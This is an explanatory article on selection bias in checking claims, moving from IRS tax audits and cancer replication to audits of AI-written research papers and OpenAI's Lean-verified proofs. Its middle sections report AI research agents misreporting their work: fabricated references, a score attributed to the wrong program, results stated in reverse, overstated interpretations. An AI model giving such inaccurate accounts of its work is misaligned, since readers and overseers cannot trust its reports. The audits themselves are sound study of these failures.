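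Offshore accounts were even harder to find. After the government began a crackdown in 2008, tens of thousands of Americans disclosed hidden foreign accounts. Random audits had previously checked 98 of them for compliance with the rules on reporting such accounts, and had flagged fewer than 5. This sample is small and somewhat understates how often auditors caught evaders, since people already caught had no reason to come forward later. But nearly 7% of the top 0.01% appeared on the researchers' lists of likely offshore evaders, far more than the random audits would suggest.

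The IRS also does audits that it does not choose at random, and each year these covered about 17% of the top 0.01%. Even if everyone else in that group had paid in full, the unpaid tax these audits found would be 1.2% of what the group owed. The random audits gave a figure below 0.05% for the whole group.

The IRS estimates how much unreported income its auditors miss by comparing them with one another. The most thorough auditors find about three times as much as the average auditor, so the IRS estimates what they would have found if they had audited everyone. This assumes that the most thorough auditors find everything. If hardly any auditor opens a partnership's books, comparing auditors cannot reveal what is in them. Comparing AI reviewers has the same limit. Seven of the 100 planted errors went undetected by every system that Litvak tested.

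Guyton and colleagues had to make assumptions to estimate the unreported income that no auditor finds. They started with an outside estimate that US households held $1,058 billion in tax havens in 2007. They assumed that 95% of it was hidden and that it earned 6% a year, which gives about $60 billion of unreported income. For partnerships and S corporations, they assumed that owners failed to report 20% of business income, and that this missing income was distributed like the reported income. They repeated the calculation with lower and higher assumptions. The table shows the results for the top 1%.

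| What the estimate includes | Unreported share of true income, top 1% |
|---|---|
| Random audits alone | 2.3% |
| Random audits, plus offshore and company income | 9.2% (5.6% to 14.9%) |
| Random audits with a correction for less thorough auditors | 12.4% |
| All of these | 17.1% (14.1% to 21.8%) |

The 2021 version had a higher final estimate. Guyton and colleagues estimated that the top 1% left 21% of their income unreported, compared with about 7% for the bottom half of the population. Before an adjustment for offshore and company income added 6 percentage points, the estimate for the top 1% was about 15%.

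The economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter objected in 2021 that these methods had an "inherent upward bias". Much of the argument was about the correction for less thorough auditors, which multiplies the evasion each audit found by roughly the same factor. Someone with a lot of detected evasion probably had a thorough auditor, so the correction exaggerates what that person is still hiding.

Reck and colleagues answered that the opposite error is just as real. If 10% of auditors find all evasion and the rest find a fifth of it, together they find 28%, so the method multiplies every amount by about 3.6. That is too high for people with a thorough auditor, whose multiplier should be 1, and too low for everyone else, whose multiplier should be 5. Which error matters more at the top depends on details that nobody has observed. When Reck and colleagues gave smaller multipliers to people with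 more detected evasion, the estimate for the top 1% fell if they used total income, but stayed about the same or rose if they treated each type of income separately.

The two sides have not settled this. In a statement that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023), Splinter wrote that only 16% of unreported income belongs to the top 1%, and that this fits the audit data. The 2025 revision by Guyton and colleagues puts the share between 21.9% and 39.4%, and suggests that Auten and Splinter's figure is lower because their data and methods leave out offshore and company evasion. Splinter, William Gorman and Jamie McGuire reported in *Who Evades Taxes?* (2025), which Splinter summarises on his website, that the poorest fifth fail to comply at four times the rate of the top 1%. That study also uses random audits, so it may well inherit their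 blind spot. (The wider quarrel over American inequality depends much less on this. Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, attribute only 5% of the disagreement about the trend since 1979 to tax evasion.)

Auten and Splinter's 2021 comment did not dispute that random audits miss much of the evasion through offshore accounts and private companies. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the audits make the richest look more compliant than they are, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Reck and colleagues blame the audit procedures, not the random selection of taxpayers. An institute that drew AI-written papers at random and then only reran their code would make the same mistake. Even with a representative sample of papers, it would not be checking a representative sample of their claims.

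### Experiments that nobody could repeat

Doctors chose whom to check in the scan example, but the researchers in the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology planned to check everything on their list and found that they couldn't. Chemistry World's *Replication failures cast doubt on some cancer studies* reports that they had picked 53 papers from 2010 to 2012 by citations and readership.

| | Planned | Completed | Share completed |
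|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 53 | 23 | 43% |
| Experiments | 193 | 50 | 26% |

The main reason was that some of the original authors did not share enough about their data, reagents (the chemicals and biological materials used in an experiment) or procedures. During planning, Errington and colleagues had rated all 193 experiments on factors such as whether the data and code were available, whether the original authors offered to share key reagents, and how much of the protocol needed clarifying.

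*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* reports that the 50 completed experiments tested 158 effects. In the original papers, 136 of these were positive results and 22 were null results, meaning no effect was found. The researchers could apply five yes-or-no tests of replication success to 112 of the effects, and 46% of those passed at least three.

The estimate that about half of prominent cancer findings hold up covers only the experiments that somebody managed to repeat. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that 46% of the 50 completed experiments succeeded. The success rate for the full list would be 12% if the other 143 would all have failed and 86% if they would all have succeeded, so the evidence does not support a precise rate. Brian Nosek, whose Center for Open Science oversaw the project, told Chemistry World only that the credibility of published cancer findings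 was less certain than people had thought, which the evidence does support.

The missing experiments may have been less likely to succeed than the completed ones. Authors who doubt their own result have less reason to help someone test it, and a laboratory that kept poor records may have been careless in other ways. If only 20% of the missing experiments would have succeeded, the success rate for the full list is 27%. But some experiments may have dropped out because they needed a rare cell line or a difficult technique, which has little to do with whether the finding is true. A busy author may also ignore emails about a sound study. If 60% of the missing experiments would have succeeded, the full rate is 56%.

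Researchers could use the planning records to group the experiments by how much the authors helped, calculate a success rate for each group, and weight the groups as Begg and Greenes did with scan results. This would fail for any group with no completed experiments, and the groups with the least cooperative authors are the most likely to have none. The project also chose highly cited papers, which may replicate better or worse than ordinary ones, so even completing all 193 experiments would not have given a replication rate for cancer research in general.

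### What carries over to AI-generated research

The medical correction carries over best to claims that have a definitive test where expense is the only obstacle. In the invented antibiotic paper, another laboratory can determine whether deleting gene R makes resistant bacteria susceptible. If auditors sent some laboratory findings from many such papers for repetition, and recorded why they chose each one, they could estimate an error rate for the rest. They would need enough repetitions to find more than a handful of errors, or the estimate would be as fragile as the one from 5 cancers in 40 biopsies.

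Missing information should be a smaller problem for AI-generated research than it was for the cancer project, at least when the work is done on a computer. An AI system can save its code, data and every failed run as it works, so nobody has to rely on a scientist's memory of what happened eight years ago. Repeating a laboratory experiment still requires the right bacteria and reagents, even if an AI wrote the paper. Auditors should still report the checks they started but could not finish, because a rate based only on finished checks would hide the problem of missing information that the cancer project revealed.

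Tax evasion differs from error in research because people who hide income usually know they are doing it. Guyton and colleagues argue that concealment has a fixed cost, such as the fees for setting up a shell company, which only people with high incomes find worth paying. They also argue that frequent audits make concealment more attractive if auditors are unlikely to detect it. But if developers of an AI system keep the versions whose papers pass automatic checks, they remove the errors those checks catch and leave the others, even if nobody intended to hide anything.

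The tax researchers also had evidence from outside the audits, because banks handed over records and account holders came forward. The researchers could then look up what the auditors had said about the same people. Later work can provide a similar check on published research by contradicting a finding, but this can take years and happens mainly to findings that other scientists try to use.

The comparison with medicine doesn't hold for claims that have no definitive test. In the scan example, a biopsy could in principle show whether each of the 500 patients has cancer. For the claim that gene R causes resistance by pumping the drug out of the cell, experiments can rule out other explanations, but scientists may disagree about when they have ruled out enough.

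Auditors could ask specialists to judge such claims and enter their verdicts in the table in place of biopsy results. The correction would then estimate how often specialists would reject the unchecked claims, which is useful but is not the same as how often those claims are wrong. Combining that estimate with an error rate from rerun code would repeat the problem in the lung-scan study, where some patients had angiography and others had only follow-up. Whether the finding opens a route to new treatments may not be known for a decade, and until then even the best specialist can only forecast the answer.

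## Are hard-to-check claims in AI-written research wrong more often?

Hard-to-check claims in AI-written research are probably wrong more often, but only a few small studies address the question, and most of them measure something slightly different. The most direct evidence comes from *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, a paper by the developers of XCIENTIST, an AI research system built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They audited claims made by XCIENTIST and three other systems, EvoScientist, InternAgent-1.5 and AI-Scientist-v2. All four had worked on the same three problems: giving AI agents a memory, forecasting traffic, and solving heat equations with neural networks.

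A language model extracted each system's main conclusions and compared them with the files the system had saved. A claim could fail by misstating the earlier work it cites, crediting a result to a method that the code didn't run, or going beyond what the experiments support. A claim that needed checking for two of these errors produced two records. The model worked within a fixed budget and labelled each record as supported, mismatched or unverifiable.

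The model settled half of the 344 records from the three other systems, and 14 of those 172 (8.1%) were mismatches. The researchers then gave the remaining 172 to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web for more evidence. It found 34 mismatches (19.8%) and support for 113 records, and could not resolve the other 25.

| System | Mismatches among records settled at first | Mismatches among the rest, after the second review | Still open |
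|---|---|---|---|
| EvoScientist | 1 of 55 (2%) | 8 of 56 (14%) | 9 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 6 of 46 (13%) | 10 of 65 (15%) | 9 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 7 of 71 (10%) | 16 of 51 (31%) | 7 |
| These three together | 14 of 172 (8%) | 34 of 172 (20%) | 25 |
| XCIENTIST | 3 of 336 (1%) | 1 of 26 (4%) | 3 |

After the first review, the mismatch rate for all 344 records could have been anywhere from 4.1%, if the 14 known mismatches were the only ones, to 54.1%, if all 172 unsettled records were also mismatches. The second review raised the known mismatches to 48 and left 25 records unsettled, narrowing the range to 14.0%–21.2%. If all the verdicts are right, applying the first review's rate of 8.1% to every record would have given an estimate well below even the new lower bound.

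The first review also settled some kinds of claim much more often than others:

| What the claim had to match | Records | Not settled at first | Mismatches among those settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier work it cites | 59 | 34 (58%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| The code that ran | 114 | 86 (75%) | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| The experimental results | 171 | 52 (30%) | 6 of 119 (5%) |

It did best on claims about experimental results, which also had the lowest mismatch rate among settled records. An analyst could try to correct for this by assuming that unsettled records have mismatches as often as settled ones of the same kind, much as Begg and Greenes did with scan results. That assumption predicts about 17 mismatches among the 172 unsettled records, slightly more than the 14 that the overall rate predicts. The second review found twice as many. If its verdicts are right, most of the extra mismatches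 were in records that were harder to settle than others of their kind, and sorting claims by kind would not have revealed them.

### Could the second review explain the difference?

The two mismatch rates come from different reviewers. The second reviewer never looked at the records the first had settled, and might have found mismatches there too. To bring that group up to 34 mismatches, the second reviewer would have had to reject 20 of the 158 records that the first accepted, or about one in eight.

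A change of reviewer could plausibly do that. In *Beyond fabrication*, two AI judges graded the same 30 AI-written papers by the same criteria. They disagreed on about 19% of the individual research-integrity verdicts, and one passed 12 papers while the other passed 6. The XCIENTIST researchers could test this explanation by giving GPT-6 Astra a random sample of the settled records to review.

GPT-6 Astra may also have been wrong about some of the 34. Human reviewers looked at 20 records from the audit, kept 14 of the automatic labels, and changed the other six to "supported". Five of the six had been unverifiable until the reviewers found missing run files or results, and one had been a mismatch until they read a sentence about earlier studies less strictly. None of the ten unverifiable records in this group turned out to be a mismatch. That is weak evidence against the second review, because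 if a fifth of such records were mismatches, a random sample of ten would still contain none about one time in nine.

Only two of the 20 records were mismatches from the three other systems, and the human reviewers overturned one of them. The figure of 34 therefore rests almost entirely on a language model's judgment. If 20 of the 34 verdicts were wrong, the difference between the two groups would disappear. XCIENTIST's developers also had an interest in finding faults in competing systems.

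In the audit, the first reviewer had to confirm everything a claim required to label a record as supported, but only one failure to label it a mismatch. Mismatches were therefore easier to settle, which should have raised the error rate among the settled records, but that rate was still lower.

Even if every verdict is right, "unverifiable" in this audit does not mean "hard to check". Many of these records were just badly documented. InternAgent-1.5, for example, claimed that one way of modelling change over time beat another, and human reviewers could confirm it once they found the files showing which code had run. Others really were hard to check. AI-Scientist-v2 claimed that earlier researchers had never separately tested a certain idea, and neither the model nor the human reviewers could settle this, because researchers may run a test without mentioning it in a paper.

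Mismatches also vary in how much they matter. XCIENTIST reported that one design reduced forecasting errors by 1.06% to 1.75%, while a recalculation gave 1.05% to 1.76%. AI-Scientist-v2 reported that a training technique helped on one task and harmed two others, but its own results showed the reverse. The audit counts each of these as one mismatch.

### The same people judging both groups

*Beyond fabrication* avoids the problem of different reviewers. Its researchers traced 211 numerical results from papers by AI agents to the agents' files, without seeing whether an automatic checker had certified them. Of the 85 numbers the checker had certified, 7 (8%) lacked support, compared with 46 (37%) of the 126 it had not certified.

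This difference is larger than the one in the XCIENTIST audit, but it measures something different. A certified number has passed a check, while a settled record in the XCIENTIST audit could have passed or failed. Any checker that works should leave fewer errors among the numbers it passes. The comparison therefore shows that the checker is useful, but it is weaker evidence on whether the numbers it cannot check are wrong more often.

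In the same study, an AI judge had earlier applied only two or three criteria per paper to the reported numbers, mostly to the headline results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 failed 14% of these criteria, compared with 39% to 58% for the weakest agents. But when the automatic checker went through all the numbers in the papers it could process, it certified only 14% of those from Opus 5.5, about as few as for the weakest agents, and 76% of those from GPT-6 Astra.

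The researchers suggest that Opus 5.5 reports its headline numbers correctly but is less careful with the rest. They treat this as a hypothesis because the checker misses many numbers that do have a source. When they read 14 of the uncertified numbers by hand, some were traceable but were in sentences with many other figures, and others appeared in no file. If they are right, checking only what is convenient can mislead even among numbers, the easiest kind of claim to check, because an agent's most prominent numbers may be its most accurate.

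### Easy claims can be bad too

None of this means that easy claims are reliable. Meng and colleagues audited 15 papers from each of five AI systems, all on the same five problems in computer systems. The table shows three of their four checks. (They left out the scores for one problem, because these depend on how fast the computer is.)

| System | Papers whose score they confirmed | Fabricated references | Papers whose method matches the code |
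|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 (42%) | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 (42%) | 3 of 196 (2%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 (92%) | 42 of 201 (21%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 (75%) | 21 of 222 (9%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 (100%) | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 (93%) |

The auditors designed ScientistOne, their own system, to pass checks like these. Each of the other four systems failed badly on at least one check. AI-Scientist-v2's result in the last column is unreliable, because the auditors had to rewrite many of its instructions to make it work on these problems, and its files ended up with a lot of code unrelated to the method.

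Some of the failures would seriously mislead a reader. In four papers, AI-Scientist-v2 reported the score of a different program from the one it submitted. One of these papers gives 25.39 for a program that scores 22.79. In one paper, DeepScientist treated a higher cost as better, so it presented the highest-cost result as the best. Other failures matter less. Some of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed on rerunning because a helper file was missing, and its three fabricated references all cite the same real paper under a wrong title.

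References to real papers can also contain errors. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) examined 641 references that AI models from mid-2025 had suggested. Few were fabricated, but 408 misstated some detail of a real paper. A quick look at the database record would reveal most of these errors.

The audit didn't test conclusions, so the conclusions in AutoResearchClaw's papers may be sounder than its scores and methods suggest. Researchers have to measure the direction of the bias for each system rather than assume it.

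Almost all of ScientistOne's easy-to-check claims are correct, but an AI reviewer accepted only 6 of its 15 papers and rated their soundness at 2.3 out of 4 on average. Meng and colleagues found that the rejected papers contained exaggerated descriptions such as "near-optimal", which their verification software doesn't fully catch. This suggests that the hard-to-check claims are the weaker part of ScientistOne's papers. However, the reviewer also marked papers down for missing comparisons with published methods, so its scores don't measure how often claims are wrong.

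### Statements graded by kind

The best comparison between kinds of claim comes from Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*. Kosmos is an AI system that receives a dataset and a research question, works for up to 12 hours and then writes reports in which every statement cites either code or a publication. Its developers took 102 statements from three reports and had scientists judge them without seeing the cited code or papers. The developers published percentages, from which the counts follow:

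| Kind of statement | How the scientists judged it | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Redo the analysis | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
| Literature | Search the literature | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
| Synthesis | Decide whether it follows from the report | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |
| All | | 81 of 102 (79.4%) |

A synthesis statement interprets the results, often by combining them with earlier findings. These statements failed nearly three times as often as statements about data analysis. Mitchener and colleagues think this is probably because Kosmos treats statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. Evaluators also noticed that it tends to overstate its claims.

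In this sample, someone who checked only the statements about data and literature would have found 13 errors in 83, an apparent error rate of 15.7%. The rate for all 102 statements is 20.6%, so the selection bias is about 5 percentage points. It is this small only because synthesis statements made up less than a fifth of the sample. Those statements may still matter most to a reader who wants to know what was discovered. In the invented antibiotic paper, the claim that gene R works by pumping out the drug would be a synthesis statement.

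The accuracy estimate for synthesis statements is very rough because it is based on only 19 of them, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 80%. The developers also chose the three reports themselves, as representative examples.

A bigger problem is that the scientists applied a different standard to each kind of statement. They could accept a data statement as long as its central idea held, even if their own numbers differed somewhat. For synthesis statements, they had to assume the results in the report were correct and judge only whether the interpretation followed from them. A sensible interpretation of a faulty analysis would therefore count as accurate, so the share of synthesis statements that are true could be lower than 57.9%.

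The share of interpretations that are true could also be higher than 57.9%, because the scientists rejected interpretations that lacked support, whether or not they were false. In one report, Kosmos found a small change in the fats in the brains of cooled mice and concluded that it might help cell membranes keep working in the cold. The evaluator rejected this conclusion because the change was small and the evidence thin, but added that more data could support it. Part of the gap between 85.5% and 57.9% may therefore come from the grading rules.

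In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) independently tested three of Kosmos's hypotheses about radiation biology. They checked whether the genes Kosmos had picked were better predictors than randomly chosen genes.

- Kosmos proposed that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage. In the four available cell lines, 76% of random gene sets showed a correlation at least as strong, so Nusrat and Nusrat rejected the hypothesis.
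- It named two genes that should predict how breast cancer cells respond to radiation. One of them, CDO1, did better than 99.6% of random genes. The other, OGT, did no better than chance.
- It proposed 12 genes whose activity should predict whether prostate cancer returns after treatment. They ranked patients by risk better than 98% of random sets did, but 37% of random sets separated high-risk from low-risk patients at least as strongly. Nusrat and Nusrat called the result uncertain.

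Three hypotheses are far too few to estimate an error rate, and there were no easy-to-check claims to compare them with. But the prostate result shows that an accurate number can be given a doubtful interpretation. Anyone who repeated the calculation would confirm that the 12-gene score was clearly associated with recurrence (p = 0.007). They would not learn that over a third of random gene sets give an association just as strong, which makes it doubtful that these 12 genes are special.

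### How much the comparisons support

Hard-to-check claims may be wrong more often partly because AI systems get less feedback on them. A system can rerun code until it works, but it has no comparable test for whether an interpretation is wrong. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed work up to June 2026 and found that AI does best on structured tasks whose results can be checked outside the model, and much worse on tasks that require novelty or scientific judgment. This finding is about performance on tasks, though, not the accuracy of claims, and a system that is bad at judging novelty could still write papers that claim very little.

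The actual comparisons (the XCIENTIST audit, the study of numerical claims and the Kosmos evaluation) all found more errors in the group that was harder to settle or judge. Jeong's audit of AI agents' citations fits the pattern, since far more citations failed to support the claim than failed to lead to a real paper.

Only the Kosmos evaluation separates interpretations from more routine claims, and it includes 19 interpretations, all from one 2025 system. None of these studies repeated a laboratory experiment or estimated how often claims of novelty or importance are wrong. They mostly measured whether a claim has support, which is related to, but not the same as, whether it is true.

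Newer audits won't necessarily measure how often hard-to-check claims are wrong. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) describes a method for finding factual errors in AI-written papers by comparing them with the original papers they are meant to reconstruct. A language model extracts only "concrete and verifiable" claims and skips the conclusion section. A second model then re-examines only the claims that seem to contradict the original, so this step can remove false alarms but can't find errors the first model missed. The method is a reasonable way to count hallucinations, but it leaves out many of the claims whose error rate is least known.

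For now, it is reasonable to expect interpretations in an AI-written paper to be wrong more often than its routine claims, unless there is evidence to the contrary for the system that wrote it. There is no good basis for a general figure for the difference. It was 26 percentage points between interpretations and other statements in the Kosmos reports, but only 2 points between unsettled and settled records for InternAgent-1.5. Both numbers could change considerably if the same reviewers judged every claim by the same standard.

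## What does a machine-checked proof leave unchecked?

Computer checking works best in mathematics. Theorems whose proofs Lean has accepted are almost never wrong, so any faults in a paper that presents them must be in its other claims. OpenAI published many Lean proofs in 2026, and the complaints that followed illustrate these faults.

A Lean file contains a formal statement of the theorem and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains that if the kernel accepts the proof, then it proves the formal statement, given the definitions and axioms in use. Two simple ways to cheat are to write "sorry", which makes Lean skip a step, and to assume an extra axiom. Both are easy to find by searching the files. If neither is there, readers can treat the formal theorem as proved, even if an AI wrote the proof and no human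 has read it.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, distinguish the formal theorem from two other things that people easily confuse with it:

| | What it is | What follows from Lean's acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Formal theorem | The statement written in Lean | It is true |
| Published theorem | The statement in the manuscript, with a written proof | It is true if it means the same as the formal theorem, but the written proof may still be wrong |
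| Advertised achievement | What the authors say the result amounts to, such as the first progress on an old problem | Nothing about novelty, credit or importance |

### How often does the translation go wrong?

Even experts make mistakes when they write a theorem in Lean. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems from a leading journal, which people formalised by hand and then reviewed. AI models later found mistakes in 11 of the formal statements. In another seven cases, the published theorem itself was false because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

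AI systems make these mistakes too. The system in *Paper2Lean* (2026) translates whole research papers into Lean, and all of its projects compiled without gaps. Experts judged 473 of 494 items faithful to the papers, so about 4% passed Lean's check but did not match the source. This doesn't show that the AI was more reliable than the experts in the other project, because the two projects covered different mathematics and different people judged the results.

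Meta's attempt in 2026 to translate 26 textbooks into Lean was a much worse case. According to *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), Meta reported 45,000 verified Lean declarations, and other AI systems had done most of the checking for meaning. For one book, Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements. A Lean user who went through them could not find one without a fatal error.

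Comparing a formal statement with its source is usually much less work than checking the proof. A reader has to understand the theorem and the definitions behind it, but can skip most of the supporting lemmas. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) describes a project on Brownian motion whose main theorem depends on a network of 227 items. A software tool selected 14 of them for a check of their meaning.

### Ten correct results and a dispute about credit

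On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results, including new limits on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal model found the arguments and people turned them into manuscripts with the model's help. The model then wrote a Lean proof of each result. The software company noze reports in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* that the ten main files contain no added axioms and no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

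Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 assessments of the manuscripts, with at least one for each result. No confirmed error in a principal result remained unresolved. This is moderately good evidence for the manuscripts, but the assessments differ in depth, they may not come from 18 independent reviewers, and Sienicki and Sienicki took part in the project whose record they summarise. The formal theorems do not depend on these assessments, since Lean had already accepted the proofs.

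The chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which concerns the largest possible volume of certain convex shapes, shows the difference between a theorem and its written proof. One specialist asked for a major revision because several steps were too compressed to verify. This criticism applies to the text, and a reader who can't follow those steps can still rely on the Lean proof for the formal theorem.

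Human checking had its own failures. An early review of the chapter on quantum games reported an error in a formula about the probability of failure. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped an overbar, which made the formula about the probability of success instead. The objection was right about the altered formula, but OpenAI hadn't written that formula, so the reviewers withdrew the claim.

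The complaints that held up were about credit and novelty. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator. OpenAI presented the argument as its own. Miller says OpenAI effectively plagiarised the work, and he considers this part of a systematic pattern that points to misconduct.

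Another of the ten results answers an old question about groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetry. The question was whether every group is sofic, meaning that simpler groups can approximate it in a particular way. OpenAI's model constructed a group that is not. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge found that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Fournier-Facio thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to credit these ideas in the manuscript, and faults the company's publicity instead. The original announcement claimed that the problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". OpenAI later changed the wording.

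An OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American that the company takes responsibility for the correctness of the results and meets the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. The company also planned small updates to the paper. This response addresses correctness, which Miller and Fournier-Facio had not questioned. Fournier-Facio has built on the group result in a later paper.

The reviewers of a third result, on how hard it is to compute a quantity called the permanent, made a milder version of the same complaint. They thought the proofs were very likely correct, but said the general methods already existed and wanted the text to be clearer about which parts were new.

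Someone who judged the ten papers only by their Lean files would have found nothing wrong, but experts objected to at least three of them over credit or novelty. Ten papers are too few to estimate an error rate, and OpenAI chose which results to announce. Still, the example shows that papers can have a perfect record on one kind of claim and a poor record on another.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success. Any failed attempts matter to readers who take the ten results as evidence of how capable the model is, though they don't make a proved theorem any less true.

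### A proved theorem with an unchecked written proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether their solutions always stay smooth. In September 2026, Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reported that an internal OpenAI model had produced a proof that a solution in three dimensions can lose smoothness by developing a singularity in finite time. The model took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

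The Lean proof establishes the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues asked whether it also confirms the argument in OpenAI's manuscript, and found that it doesn't.

In the first example, which is school-level, GPT-6 Astra was asked to put a faulty proof into Lean, keeping the same argument. The proof was meant to show that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. It factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors. The theorem was true and Lean was right to accept the model's proof, but the user's original proof was still wrong.

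One lemma in the Navier–Stokes manuscript concerns the equation Nφ = F on a two-dimensional torus (a square whose opposite edges are joined), where F is a known function, φ is the unknown, and N takes the derivative in a fixed direction. The lemma bounds φ and its first m derivatives using the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest theorem in the Lean files needs the first m + 5.

The extra derivative comes from a difference in method. Both proofs write F as a sum of waves with different frequencies k. Solving for φ can enlarge each wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, while each additional bounded derivative of F shrinks the bound on the wave by a similar factor. With four additional derivatives, the terms fall off like 1/(1 + |k|)³, just fast enough for the sum over all frequencies to be finite. The Lean proof uses a sum whose terms fall off like 1/(1 + |k|)⁴, so it needs a fifth derivative.

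The Lean bound is weaker because it assumes more about F. The Lean proof still reaches the final theorem, since F is infinitely differentiable. But a mathematician who wanted to reuse the lemma for a function with only m + 4 derivatives would have to rely on the written argument alone.

The manuscript and the Lean proof also use different bounds on the fluid's pressure, which help to show that two solutions must be identical. The manuscript's bound depends on the size of the difference between the two solutions' velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how quickly this difference varies in space, but it holds at every moment rather than almost every moment, so neither bound is a weaker form of the other. The manuscript also relies on a published theorem that the Lean proof does not use.

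Bastounis and colleagues document two mismatches between the manuscript and the Lean files, but they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They report only two because each comparison took a lot of careful manual work, so nobody knows how much of the manuscript matches the Lean files. AI may make such comparisons easier. When they pointed GPT-6 Astra to the two passages and asked about discrepancies, it described each mismatch in a little over three minutes.

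This matters to people who want to learn the method or use its intermediate results, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the equations can develop a singularity. Learning methods and finding results to use are a large part of why mathematicians read proofs.

### Why no translator can be right every time

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that some translation problems have no general solution. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 always works. The book then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

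A faithful translator would have to refuse, since r doesn't exist. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation therefore makes n equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean confirms the formula for the number 1, even though r in the book's sentence refers to nothing.

In this example, n clearly doesn't exist. With more complicated equations, it can be extremely hard to tell. Bastounis and colleagues prove that if the equations may have nine or more unknowns, no computer program can always decide whether a definition of this kind picks out a number. Even a program that could solve the halting problem, which asks whether any given program will ever stop, would fail on some of these definitions. So nobody can build a translator that always answers and is never wrong.

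This result is about the worst case, so it doesn't imply that translations of ordinary papers are often wrong. The experts who checked *Paper2Lean*'s output found that most of the translations were right. A translator could also decline to answer when it isn't sure. The result also doesn't show that people would do better, since nobody has a general method for these definitions. In practice, the more serious risk is probably an ordinary misreading that nobody looks for because the file compiled.

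### The October 2026 catalogue

The ten results and the Navier–Stokes theorem all had Lean proofs, but most of the results in OpenAI's next release did not. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough. Eigner and colleagues note that about 58% of the main results had no Lean version, and that OpenAI warned in the repository that some of the results without one "could have issues".

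The warning proved right within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. OpenAI withdrew all three, leaving the 719 that Eigner and colleagues count. It also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs, correct statements and clarify hypotheses.

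Retraction Watch does not report whether the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean versions. Their main results very probably had none, because a theorem with a faithful Lean proof would still have held when its written argument failed, and OpenAI could have repaired the manuscript instead of withdrawing it. Some of the 14 revised manuscripts may well have Lean proofs, since the text can misstate a theorem or omit a hypothesis even when the formal proof is valid.

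Accounts differ on who found the sign error. OpenAI says its own audit found it, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The Infobae report, published on 29 November, still gives the number of withdrawals as three.

Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) were withdrawn, but the share that are wrong is unknown because nobody has checked them all. If every Lean version is faithful and all the withdrawn results were among the 58% without one, the share of wrong main results could be anywhere from under 1% to 58%. It is unlikely to be near the top of that range. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly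 serious ones. Sutherland is most worried about the results without Lean proofs.

The results without Lean versions may also differ from those with them. Formalising a result is easier when Lean's library already contains the necessary definitions, and impossible when the result is false. Some fields may therefore have much less coverage than others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to number theory. He found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified.

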